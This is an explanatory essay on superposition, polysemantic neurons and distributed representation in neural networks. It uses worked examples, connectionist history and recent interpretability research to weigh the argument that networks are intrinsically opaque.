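# Superposition, Distributed Representation and Whether Neural Networks Are Intrinsically Opaque

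## Neural networks, opacity and the argument in outline

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its designers choose the layout of the calculation, but a training procedure finds the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a large body of examples. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of these numbers. For most of what such a model does, not even its makers can say which internal steps took it from question to answer.

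Neural networks seem hard to understand partly because of how they store information. A network appears to represent far more concepts than it has separate places to store them, so the concepts share places, and a researcher who inspects any one place finds several concepts mixed together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have put much of their effort into undoing this overlap. Some people conclude, more pessimistically, that if the overlap is part of how networks learn, then networks are unreadable by nature and no tool will make them readable.

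### Layers, neurons and weights

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which becomes the next layer's input. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector. This vector can be thought of as a point in space. Just as three numbers specify a point in ordinary three-dimensional space, four thousand numbers specify a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. The number of dimensions at a given place in the network is the network's width there. The numbers found in training, which are mostly weights, stay fixed once training ends, while the activation vector changes with every input.

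A single neuron does a simple calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. On the input (1, 0.5, 2), the sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, so the output is 1.5. On the input (0, 1, 1), the sum is −1.5, so the output is 0. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to one large weighted sum.

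Most large language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector along for each token. Two places inside a transformer matter here. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the picture of a residual stream: a vector that runs from layer to layer, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one transformer layer, with some technical details left out, as two additions:

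$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream as it arrives. The attention part, Attn, moves information between tokens. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of all the neurons, one row per neuron, and $b_1$ holds their biases. The function $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, and $W_2$ maps the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream's width. The MLP usually has several times more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In discussions of transformers, "neuron" normally means one of these hidden MLP units, with its output taken after $\sigma$.

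In the MLP layer, $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, so each neuron is a natural candidate for having its own meaning. Nothing similar singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. If we multiply all of them by some invertible matrix and adjust the next weights to undo the multiplication, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate now holds something different. The meaning of any one coordinate may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinate system.

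### One concept, one number or several

Suppose a network has a layer of width three and has to record three facts about a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about sport, and whether it contains a question. The network could give each concept its own coordinate. Alternatively, it could give each concept a direction that runs across all three coordinates, and add up the directions of the concepts that are present.

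| | One number each | Spread over three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) |
| Sport | (0, 1, 0) | (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) |
| Question | (0, 0, 1) | (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) |
| A French text about sport, no question | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

Anyone can read the left-hand code by looking at it, but the right-hand code, a small distributed representation, looks unreadable by comparison. Its first number is zero for the French sports report because French and sport affect that number in opposite directions and their effects cancel out.

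The numbers still hold all the information. We can find out whether the text is in French by multiplying (0, 1, 1) by the French direction, number by number, and adding the results: 0 × 2/3 + 1 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 1. The same calculation gives 1 for the sport direction and 0 for the question direction. Every reading is exact because the three directions are at right angles to each other. A reader who knows the directions can read this code as easily as the other one, but knowing only the individual numbers is not enough.

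A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another. If the left-hand code must also hold a fourth concept, say legal language, the new direction has to overlap with at least one of the first three. Suppose it is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). An English contract then produces a reading of 2/3 for French, although it contains no French. Researchers call this kind of error interference. It arises from superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions from which a reader can still recover them, though imperfectly. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents and may use.

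### What it means for a network to be opaque

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical training, and machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run. Only the third is at issue here. An engineer with full access to a network can print out every weight and activation, and in that sense, as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out, the network is fully transparent. But the engineer generally lacks an interpretation of those numbers in terms of the network's subject matter.

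Most philosophers start from a definition of opacity that is older than the current wave of neural networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was writing about scientific simulations, which run through more steps than any person or group could follow. He defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to a knower at a given time if the knower does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that knower if the knower's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

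Whether a process is opaque depends on which of its elements count as relevant, and Humphreys leaves this to depend on the kind of process. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that a simulation can be divided up in many ways. A scientist may well know what each step yields if the steps are few and large, but if the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each of them matters. The same choice arises with neural networks. No one will ever review every multiplication inside a large language model, but that is also true of a weather forecast or a video game. The worry about overlapping concepts concerns larger elements, namely which features an activation vector carries and how the next layer combines them.

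Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg to explain why access to the small elements of a system may not reveal the large ones. Weinberg observed that if a computer could track every molecule in a glass of water, you would have a mountain of computer tape and still not know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. In later work, Humphreys described deep networks as having "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that this results in a loss of control over outputs, since nobody can tell how the model represents the phenomenon it makes predictions about. The notion is also used beyond philosophy of science. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies it to language models and adds that whoever has to make the decision must be able to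 inspect the steps in time.

Opacity that depends on present tools, knowledge or effort can be called relative, in contrast to essential opacity. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, notes that a process that is opaque to someone today because of something they don't know may be transparent to them later. With essential opacity, the knower's capacities set a minimum that more learning does not lower. Humphreys in effect gives an example of relative opacity when he discusses equations that only a computer can solve at present. He grants that if mathematicians found a new class of functions that solved them exactly, the step from model to application would no longer be opaque.

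Both kinds of opacity are relative to a knower, so calling a network essentially opaque always means that it is essentially opaque to human beings or to some other kind of knower. The line between the two kinds is also less firm than the words suggest. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) interprets Humphreys's "impossible" as a practical limit set by time, money and computing power, all of which can change, and philosophers have since disputed whether even simulations are essentially opaque.

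Overlap is only one possible source of opacity. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that size alone is enough to stop experts from explaining a model's outputs by inspecting it. He considers what happens when a model that is easy to read, such as a decision tree, gets bigger. A decision tree is a chain of if-then questions. A small one is easy to follow, but nobody can follow one with millions of nested questions, even though none of its concepts overlap. An argument from overlap therefore has to show that a network's parts are hard to interpret even one at a time.

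### The argument in four premises

Stated as strongly as it allows, the argument from overlap runs as follows.

1. The features that would be useful to a network outnumber its dimensions.
2. Training therefore stores features in overlapping directions, which leaves units that mix unrelated concepts.
3. Such a code cannot be resolved into parts that people can read.
4. The overlap comes from capacity pressure itself, the push from limited width and training loss to fit in more features than can each have a dimension. No better tool or design removes it.

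Hence neural networks are intrinsically opaque.

The newsletter essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* gives an informal version of Premise 1, in which a model has to compress because the world holds far more separate pieces of information than the model has parameters (weights and biases). Premise 1 itself is about dimensions, which are much scarcer than parameters. A model with billions of weights may have a residual stream only a few thousand numbers wide.

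*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, notes that when a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must serve more than one feature. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have found them in practice. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in large language models seem rarely to match a clean feature. They argue that networks can learn to represent features this way, despite the interference between them, because most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. French and legal language can share a direction with little interference if texts seldom involve either. They also suggest that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, though they were unsure how far the findings from their small experimental models would apply to real ones.

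Premise 3 is a much bigger step than it looks, because mixed units alone do not make a network unreadable. Every number in the right-hand code of the table mixes three concepts, yet anyone who has the three directions can still read the code perfectly. Premise 3 holds only if nobody can find the right directions, or if people cannot make sense of the directions they find.

Without premise 4, the argument would establish only relative opacity, meaning that researchers cannot read these codes in 2026 but might be able to by 2036. Premise 4 rules out overcoming the opacity with either better tools for reading existing networks or better designs for future ones. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, come close to asserting the whole argument. They describe superposition as an expected consequence of training highly connected networks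 and "not an accidental property of particular architectures", and they expect that attempts to locate a concept in one part of a network will usually fail. But they do not assert premise 4, because their paper proposes hardware with sparser communication and more expressive individual nodes, on which they think more readable models could run.

Other writers assert a similar conclusion on broader grounds. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI, calls the opacity of large models "a structural and enduring property", citing growth in parameters, training data and the complexity of optimisation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, partly because they form their own models of the patterns in their data.

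The main replies challenge different premises. Some researchers reject premise 3, arguing that they can recover readable parts either by learning a large dictionary of directions from a network's activation vectors or by splitting its weights into simple components. Others doubt the second half of premise 2 and argue that the neurons were readable all along; Barez and colleagues cite recent work that finds the wide hidden space of MLP layers, as it stands, more interpretable than earlier researchers had assumed. The same survey challenges premise 4 by describing superposition as a result of "architectural permissiveness", which designers could restrain by limiting how many weights or neurons take part in a computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) included among its unsolved questions what causes superposition and whether designers can restrain it in this way without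 losing much performance.

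## Distributed, polysemantic and superposed codes

A network can have distributed representations and be full of polysemantic neurons without any superposition, though researchers often use "distributed", "polysemantic" and "superposed" interchangeably. Premise 2 moves from overlapping directions to neurons that mix unrelated concepts, as though the two always occurred together.

### Distributed representation in the 1980s

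Distributed representation, the oldest of these ideas, comes from connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that modelled the mind with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, defined it as a code in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. A local representation, by contrast, gives each item its own unit. Hinton and his colleagues argued for distributed codes largely on grounds of efficiency, using a scheme they called coarse coding.

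Suppose a network has to record where a dot lies in a plane. Each unit switches on whenever the dot falls inside that unit's circular zone. If the zones are small and barely overlap, one unit is on at a time, and it fixes the position only to within one zone. If the zones are large, many units are on at once, and the dot must lie where all their zones intersect. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by how many different patterns appear as the dot travels a fixed distance. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and it crosses more edges when the zones are bigger. For $n$ units with zones of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, accuracy grows as

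$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

In six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's zone makes the code as a whole 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific. The scheme fails when several dots crowd into the same zone, because many different arrangements then switch on the same units. Coarse coding therefore needs sparse features. As a rule of thumb, a zone should be about as wide as the gap between dots that are present together.

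The same chapter works out a case with more items than units. A layer of units sits between the spelling of a word and its meaning. Each unit responds to a whole set of words, such as all four-letter words with a certain first letter, and sends a signal to every element of meaning that any word in its set has. An element comes on only if all the active units support it. The correct elements always pass this test, and the chance that a given wrong one also passes is

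$$f = \left[1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right]^{u}$$

where $u$ is the number of active units per word, $w$ is the number of words per unit, and $p$ is the share of words whose meaning includes the element. Take 100 active units per word, 200 words per unit, and elements that each occur in 1 percent of meanings. The network then handles twice as many words as it has units in the middle layer, yet a given wrong element comes on only about five times in ten million. With 400 words per unit, the figure jumps to 16 percent. With 200 words per unit but elements that occur in 10 percent of meanings, the error is practically certain. Much of the later theory of superposition is already here, including the dependence on sparsity and the use of a threshold to remove noise.

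A unit that helps represent many words may have no meaning that anyone can state. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that the numbers in a connectionist model stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. He also pointed out that nobody specifies what the hidden units should compute, even during training. If his proposal is right, a unit that seems to respond to a jumble of things may be responding to a single feature that the observer has no name for.

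By the end of the 1980s "distributed" had several meanings, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to find their core. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he concluded that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", the representation of many contents over the same space. He developed the point in a 1991 paper, "What Is the 'D' in 'PDP'?", whose title refers to parallel distributed processing, the connectionists' name for their approach. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he considered two weaker definitions. One required only that an item extend over many units, and the other was coarse coding. He preferred to call two items superposed if the same resources represent both, which makes superposition a matter of degree.

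Van Gelder's definition of superposition is broader than today's. The small code for French, sport and questions meets his criterion because it represents three concepts on the same three units. Its three directions are at right angles, so it contains no superposition in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, who observe that every neuron can help to represent every input even in a code with no more features than dimensions. Another connectionist usage is closer to the modern one. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) analysed models in which a single vector represents a set of symbols. Large sets can be retrieved if the space has enough dimensions, but "crosstalk noise" limits the accuracy. Interpretability researchers now call this noise interference.

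### Composing attributes or overlapping items

In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023), one of the researchers behind the toy-model work, argues that "distributed" covers two competing strategies. He takes his examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural coding. There are sixteen objects to represent, four shapes in each of four colours, and every neuron is either on or off. The table gives three of the codes. Its last column assumes that a neuron switches on if either of two objects would switch it on.

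| Code | Neurons | A red square | A red square and a blue circle together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | One neuron on | Two neurons on, no ambiguity |
| One for each colour, one for each shape | 8 | "Red" and "square" on | Four neurons on; a blue square and a red circle would look the same |
| A binary number for each coloured shape | 4 | 0101 | 1111, the number of some third object |

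The eight-neuron code represents an object by combining its attributes. It is distributed because each object takes more than one neuron, but every neuron has a plain meaning, so a person who understands the eight neurons understands all sixteen objects. Its one weakness is the *binding problem*, which Hinton and colleagues had also described. The code does not record which colour goes with which shape. In the four-neuron code, which Olah calls maximal superposition, the objects overlap and no neuron means anything by itself. (The numbers in the table are arbitrary.) This code saves the most space but fails badly as soon as two objects appear.

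Olah explains why a network cannot have all the advantages of both codes at once, which is easy to miss if both are called "distributed" and so look like points on one scale. A layer of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ patterns. Features that may occur in any combination need a pattern for each combination, so the layer can represent at most $m$ of them, whereas items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so it can represent up to $2^m$. Real features are somewhere in between. Most combinations of colours, topics and languages are rare, so the patterns they would have used are free for something else. Thorpe's remaining code exploits this by composing colour with shape while letting the colours share neurons, so that green, for instance, is neurons A and B on together.

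How much overlap a code can tolerate depends on what it has to represent at the same time. Elhage and colleagues give two examples from biology. Visual neurons that register spatial frequency must be able to represent white noise, which contains every frequency at once, so they have little room for overlap. An animal choosing among several well-separated targets can reach for only one at a time, so its motor neurons could represent the targets with heavily overlapping codes.

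### A definition in two parts

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turned the modern notion into a definition. Each feature $i$ has a value $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$, and the activation vector is the weighted sum $h=\sum_i f_i w_i$. A *decoder* is any rule that takes $h$ and returns an estimate $\hat f_i$ of each value. They score the estimate by the share of the feature's variance that it accounts for:

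$$R_i^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-\hat f_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A set of features is in superposition, for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

1. every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with the direction of at least one other, meaning that their inner product (multiply number by number and add) is not zero; and
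2. one and the same decoder reaches $R_i^2 \ge 1-\varepsilon$ for every feature in the set.

Neither condition refers to neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that adopts the definition, shows why with a simple test. If two features have a neuron each, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the directions to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. If the features are unrelated, both neurons are now polysemantic. But the inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the directions are still at right angles and condition 1 fails. Rotating the code back restores the original neurons without loss.

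The mixing in this example comes entirely from the choice of axes, so it can occur even when a network has enough dimensions for all its features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise says that in spaces with arbitrary axes, such as the residual stream, the coordinates will usually mix features even when there are as many dimensions as features. This explanation still gets confused with superposition. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) introduces superposition as the storage of many sparse features in fewer dimensions, then says that a neuron is polysemantic, on this view, because the axes need not match the feature directions. But mismatched axes would also make neurons polysemantic in the rotated code, where no features overlap.

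Condition 2 is needed because a shortage of dimensions forces directions to overlap but doesn't guarantee that a decoder can recover the values. If thousands of features are assigned directions in a plane and many of them are active at once, most of their values are lost. Losing information in this way is a different problem from storing it in a form that is hard to read.

### Two features in one number

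The smallest case of superposition has two features and a single dimension. Shi and colleagues work it out exactly. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores only the difference $h=f_1-f_2$. The directions are 1 and −1, which overlap as much as two directions can. The decoder estimates the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. With $p = 0.05$, the possible cases are:

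| True values $(f_1, f_2)$ | Probability | Stored number $h$ | Decoder's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9025 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0.0475 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0.0475 | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0.0025 | 0 | (0, 0), wrong |

The decoder errs only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

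At $p=0.05$ this is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. With a tolerance of 0.1, the pair counts as superposed for any $p$ up to 1/11.

A linear decoder does much worse. The best straight-line estimate of the first feature is $p+h/2$, which gives 0.55 when only the first feature is present and −0.45 when only the second is. The correct values are 1 and 0. A line that rises as $h$ goes from 0 to 1 has to fall by the same amount as $h$ goes from 0 to −1, although nothing about the first feature has changed. The resulting score is

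$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_1,h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[f_1]\,\mathrm{Var}[h]}=\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)}=\frac12$$

for every $p$. More sparsity does not help at all.

Prieto and colleagues call this *non-linear superposition*, and reserve *linear superposition* for overlapping features that a linear decoder can recover. Linear superposition depends on correlations between features. For example, if two features always occurred together, a network could add both into one number and a linear decoder could recover each by halving it. The overlap would then help, because each feature's contribution is evidence for the other.

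The gap between 0.95 and 0.5 matters because researchers often inspect networks with linear probes, which are linear decoders trained to detect some property in activation vectors. Shi and colleagues warn that a low probe score need not mean the feature is absent. The same number is almost fully readable to a decoder that can apply a ReLU but only half readable to one that cannot, so anyone who argues that a code is unreadable has to specify the decoder.

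The example also shows that sharing a dimension can reduce a network's error. A network that used its one dimension only for the first feature, and always output 0 for the second, would have a total squared error of $p=0.05$. The shared code has a total of $2p^2=0.005$, one tenth as much, and its error is lower whenever $p$ is below one half. Elhage and colleagues found trained toy models that store features in opposite pairs like this one.

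Features with overlapping directions cause error only when they occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore defines a measure, effective interference, that is zero for any two features that never occur together, whatever the angle between their directions. Angles alone are not enough to determine how much error an overlap causes.

### Three features in a plane

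Three unit vectors in a plane can be placed 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. Suppose that each vector represents a feature, that feature values are never negative, and that the decoder takes the inner product of $h$ with each vector and applies a ReLU. If only one feature is active, with value $t$, the inner products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the decoder recovers all three feature values exactly, whatever the size of $t$.

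This decoder gives wrong values when two features are active. If both have the value 1, each reads as 1/2. If one has the value 2 and the other 1, the stronger reads as 1.5 and the weaker as 0. The information is still there, because every point in the plane lies on a spoke or between two neighbouring spokes, and only one combination of those two reaches it. A decoder that identified the two spokes could recover both values exactly.

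When all three features are active, no decoder can reliably recover their values. The three directions sum to zero, so if all the features have the same value, the activation vector is zero, the same as when none are active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell these cases apart. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation vector unchanged.

A better decoder fixes the two-feature case but not the three-feature case, where the network has lost the distinction in this vector. Later layers can't recover it from this vector either, so a researcher who can't recover it has missed nothing that the network computes with at that point.

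### Overlap with room to spare

In these worked examples the features outnumber the dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that training can put unrelated features on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. They call this *incidental polysemanticity*.

Their longer report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism. A network's weights are random before training, so by chance one neuron is slightly more sensitive to dogs than the others are. Training strengthens that advantage. Lecomte and colleagues also added a penalty on the sizes of activations, which pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one that started out most sensitive to it. Sometimes the same neuron starts out most sensitive to both dogs and aeroplanes. If it responds to both with the same sign, the two features interfere, and training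 removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, a ReLU at the output separates the features, as in the one-dimensional example, so training has no pressure to move either one and the neuron continues to represent both.

With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, the probability that any two features align most strongly with the same neuron is $1/m$, and their signs differ half the time. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so about $n^2/(4m)$ neurons should end up polysemantic. The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results matched the formula well. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and still predicts about four at the largest, where there are sixteen neurons for every feature.

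The experiment's artificial setup favours polysemanticity. Every training input contained exactly one feature, so two features sharing a neuron were never present together. One reader objected that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often occurred together. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely do, but agreed that someone should measure the effect of co-occurrence. They also acknowledged that the penalty they used is uncommon in practice and left open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

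A pair of features that shares a neuron in this way meets both conditions of the definition by Prieto and colleagues, because the directions are opposite and a decoder with a ReLU recovers both values. It does not fit the older description of superposition as more features than dimensions. Premise 4 attributes overlap to capacity pressure, but capacity pressure did not cause this overlap, whether or not it counts as superposition. Adding neurons is an inefficient way to remove incidental polysemanticity, since removing nearly all of it takes on the order of $n^2$ neurons. Lecomte and colleagues suggest changing the course of training instead. For instance, one could copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to the incoming ones and train further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature. They had not yet tried this.

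### What a polysemantic neuron is evidence of

If two feature directions overlap, meaning that their inner product is nonzero, some coordinate must be nonzero in both, so at least one neuron responds to both features. Researchers would like to make the reverse inference, from a neuron that responds to both features to overlapping directions, but the rotated code is a counterexample.

Inferring that two features overlap because they share a neuron is safer in an MLP layer with ReLU neurons. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if the activation vector is simply a sum of feature directions, with no constant added, the directions have no negative entries either. Two such directions can be at right angles only if they share no neurons, so a shared neuron is evidence that the features overlap. It is not evidence that the network ran short of dimensions, since features can overlap by accident. Many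 language models use smoother functions than ReLU that allow some negative outputs, which weakens even the evidence of overlap.

A harder difficulty lies in the word "unrelated". Consider a network that has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. One way uses the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$$

with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ separately will find that every neuron responds to both, and may well record them all as polysemantic. But there are only two quantities here, and the sum and the difference are perfectly good ones. The researcher has tested for the wrong pair. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) suggests when the label is secure: if the input features are statistically independent and do not interact in the process that generates the data, a neuron that combines them is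 polysemantic. The designer of a toy model can arrange that. Nobody can check it for the concepts in a language model's training text, although for a neuron that responds to animal faces and car bodies a hidden common theme does seem far-fetched.

Finding a neuron that represents a single concept is also weak evidence against superposition in the rest of the layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that in toy models superposition produces both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, since a network may dedicate one neuron to a single feature while representing other features in shared neurons.

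A polysemantic neuron is the wrong unit to interpret on its own, at least with the observer's existing concepts, so nobody can understand a network by labelling its neurons one at a time. But polysemanticity is not enough to establish premise 2. That also requires finding the directions of the features and comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions, and nobody can count features without first deciding what counts as one.

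## What counts as a feature, and whether features are directions

Premise 1 holds that useful features outnumber dimensions. The number of dimensions is part of a network's design, but the number of features depends on what counts as one, and researchers have not agreed on that. Four definitions are in use. A feature may be

- a property of the input that people can name;
- a property that the network uses, so that some later calculation depends on its value;
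- a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron; or
- a recurring element in the shortest accurate description of the network's activation vectors.

The first definition excludes properties that a model has learned but people have no word for. The third allows for such properties, but it depends on a network that nobody has trained. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with the third in mind and warned against settling on any definition too early.

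### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Suppose a language model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional part of its residual stream. Fifty directions span that part, one for each attribute, such as size, furriness or tail length. The vector for "elephant" combines these directions according to the elephant's attributes. Some later circuits (groups of weights that do one job together) read the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read a single attribute. For example, one circuit might connect furry animals with allergies, and another might use the size direction for houses too.

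| Definition | Features in the fifty dimensions |
|---|---|
| A property people can name | No fixed number: the animals and attributes, but also pets, African mammals and anything bigger than a dog |
| A property the network uses | 1,050, if circuits read every animal and every attribute |
| A neuron in a larger network | Unknown, and it may grow with the larger network, which could have separate neurons for African and Asian elephants |
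| An element of the shortest description | 50 for a small sample of text, 1,000 for a large one |

The last row follows from a short calculation. If each input mentions one animal, describing the animal by its attributes takes fifty numbers per input. The alternative is to list the attributes of all thousand animals once, which takes 50,000 numbers, and then use one number per input to identify the animal. The second method takes fewer numbers in total after a little over a thousand inputs.

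*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives a smaller example, much like Olah's coloured shapes. If a model represents three colours and three shapes with six features, a method that keeps adding entries to its list of features may still end up with nine entries, one for each coloured shape.

The animal example also shows that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations, contrary to a common assumption. In a dictionary, the activation vector equals the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. But the animal directions alone add up to the whole vector, as do the attribute directions, so including both gives a vector twice as long as the real one. Halving every value corrects the total, but then no value matches what the circuits read. A circuit that reads only "elephant" would seem to get half its input from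 that feature and the other half from fifty attributes. The 1,050 features therefore don't form a dictionary, even though each is a single direction that a circuit can read with an inner product.

Anyone who describes the elephant circuit purely by attributes has to list fifty connections, whereas treating "elephant" as a feature requires only one. One could object that "elephant" is not a real feature here, since the model cannot represent an elephant without its attributes. That objection is fair as a point about storage, but the longer description makes it less convincing as a point about computation.

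### The linear representation hypothesis

The picture of features as directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues stated it as the claim that features correspond to directions and that the activation vector is their weighted sum. Olah later wrote, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), that this wording had run together two ideas: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly. He thought the second mattered far more, and split it into two parts:

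- **Composition as addition.** The network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** When a feature is stronger, or the model is more confident of it, its vector is longer but points the same way.

Smith distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all features this way. He considers the weak version well supported. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Researchers have used linear probes to find many properties in activation vectors, and they can often change a model's behaviour by *steering*, which means adding a vector to its activations as it runs. Another reason to expect directions is that a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so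 it can read a direction in one step.

Probing and steering test different things. In the Stanford lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, Işık separates features that a network represents linearly from features that a linear probe can extract. The earlier code $h=f_1-f_2$ satisfies both parts of the linear representation hypothesis, although a linear probe extracts its features poorly.

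### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues challenged the idea that every feature is one-dimensional. They call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into either parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would split into independent parts, and one that gave each dog breed its own direction would split into parts that never occur together. A circle doesn't split in either way, because a point's position along one axis restricts where it can be along the other.

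Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that span more than one dimension. They did this by grouping similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few learned directions). In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". During the calculation, they moved the model's position on the circle to a different day and set the rest of that activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed them.

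Olah argued that circles are compatible with both parts of the hypothesis. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, along which the feature gets stronger, and the network can still add the resulting vector to those of other features. Each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature, but there are infinitely many rays and none is more basic than the others. He suggested that the circle would look more like a single feature if "midnight on Tuesday" fell between Tuesday and Wednesday.

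Engels and colleagues saw hints of this when "very late" on a given day moved the vector towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found evidence against it. Clock times moved the vector by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and a phrase like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. When they pushed the vector halfway to the next day, the model's predicted time for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by between one and two hours. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, however, and the paper leaves open whether a continuous quantity such as colour would behave the same way.

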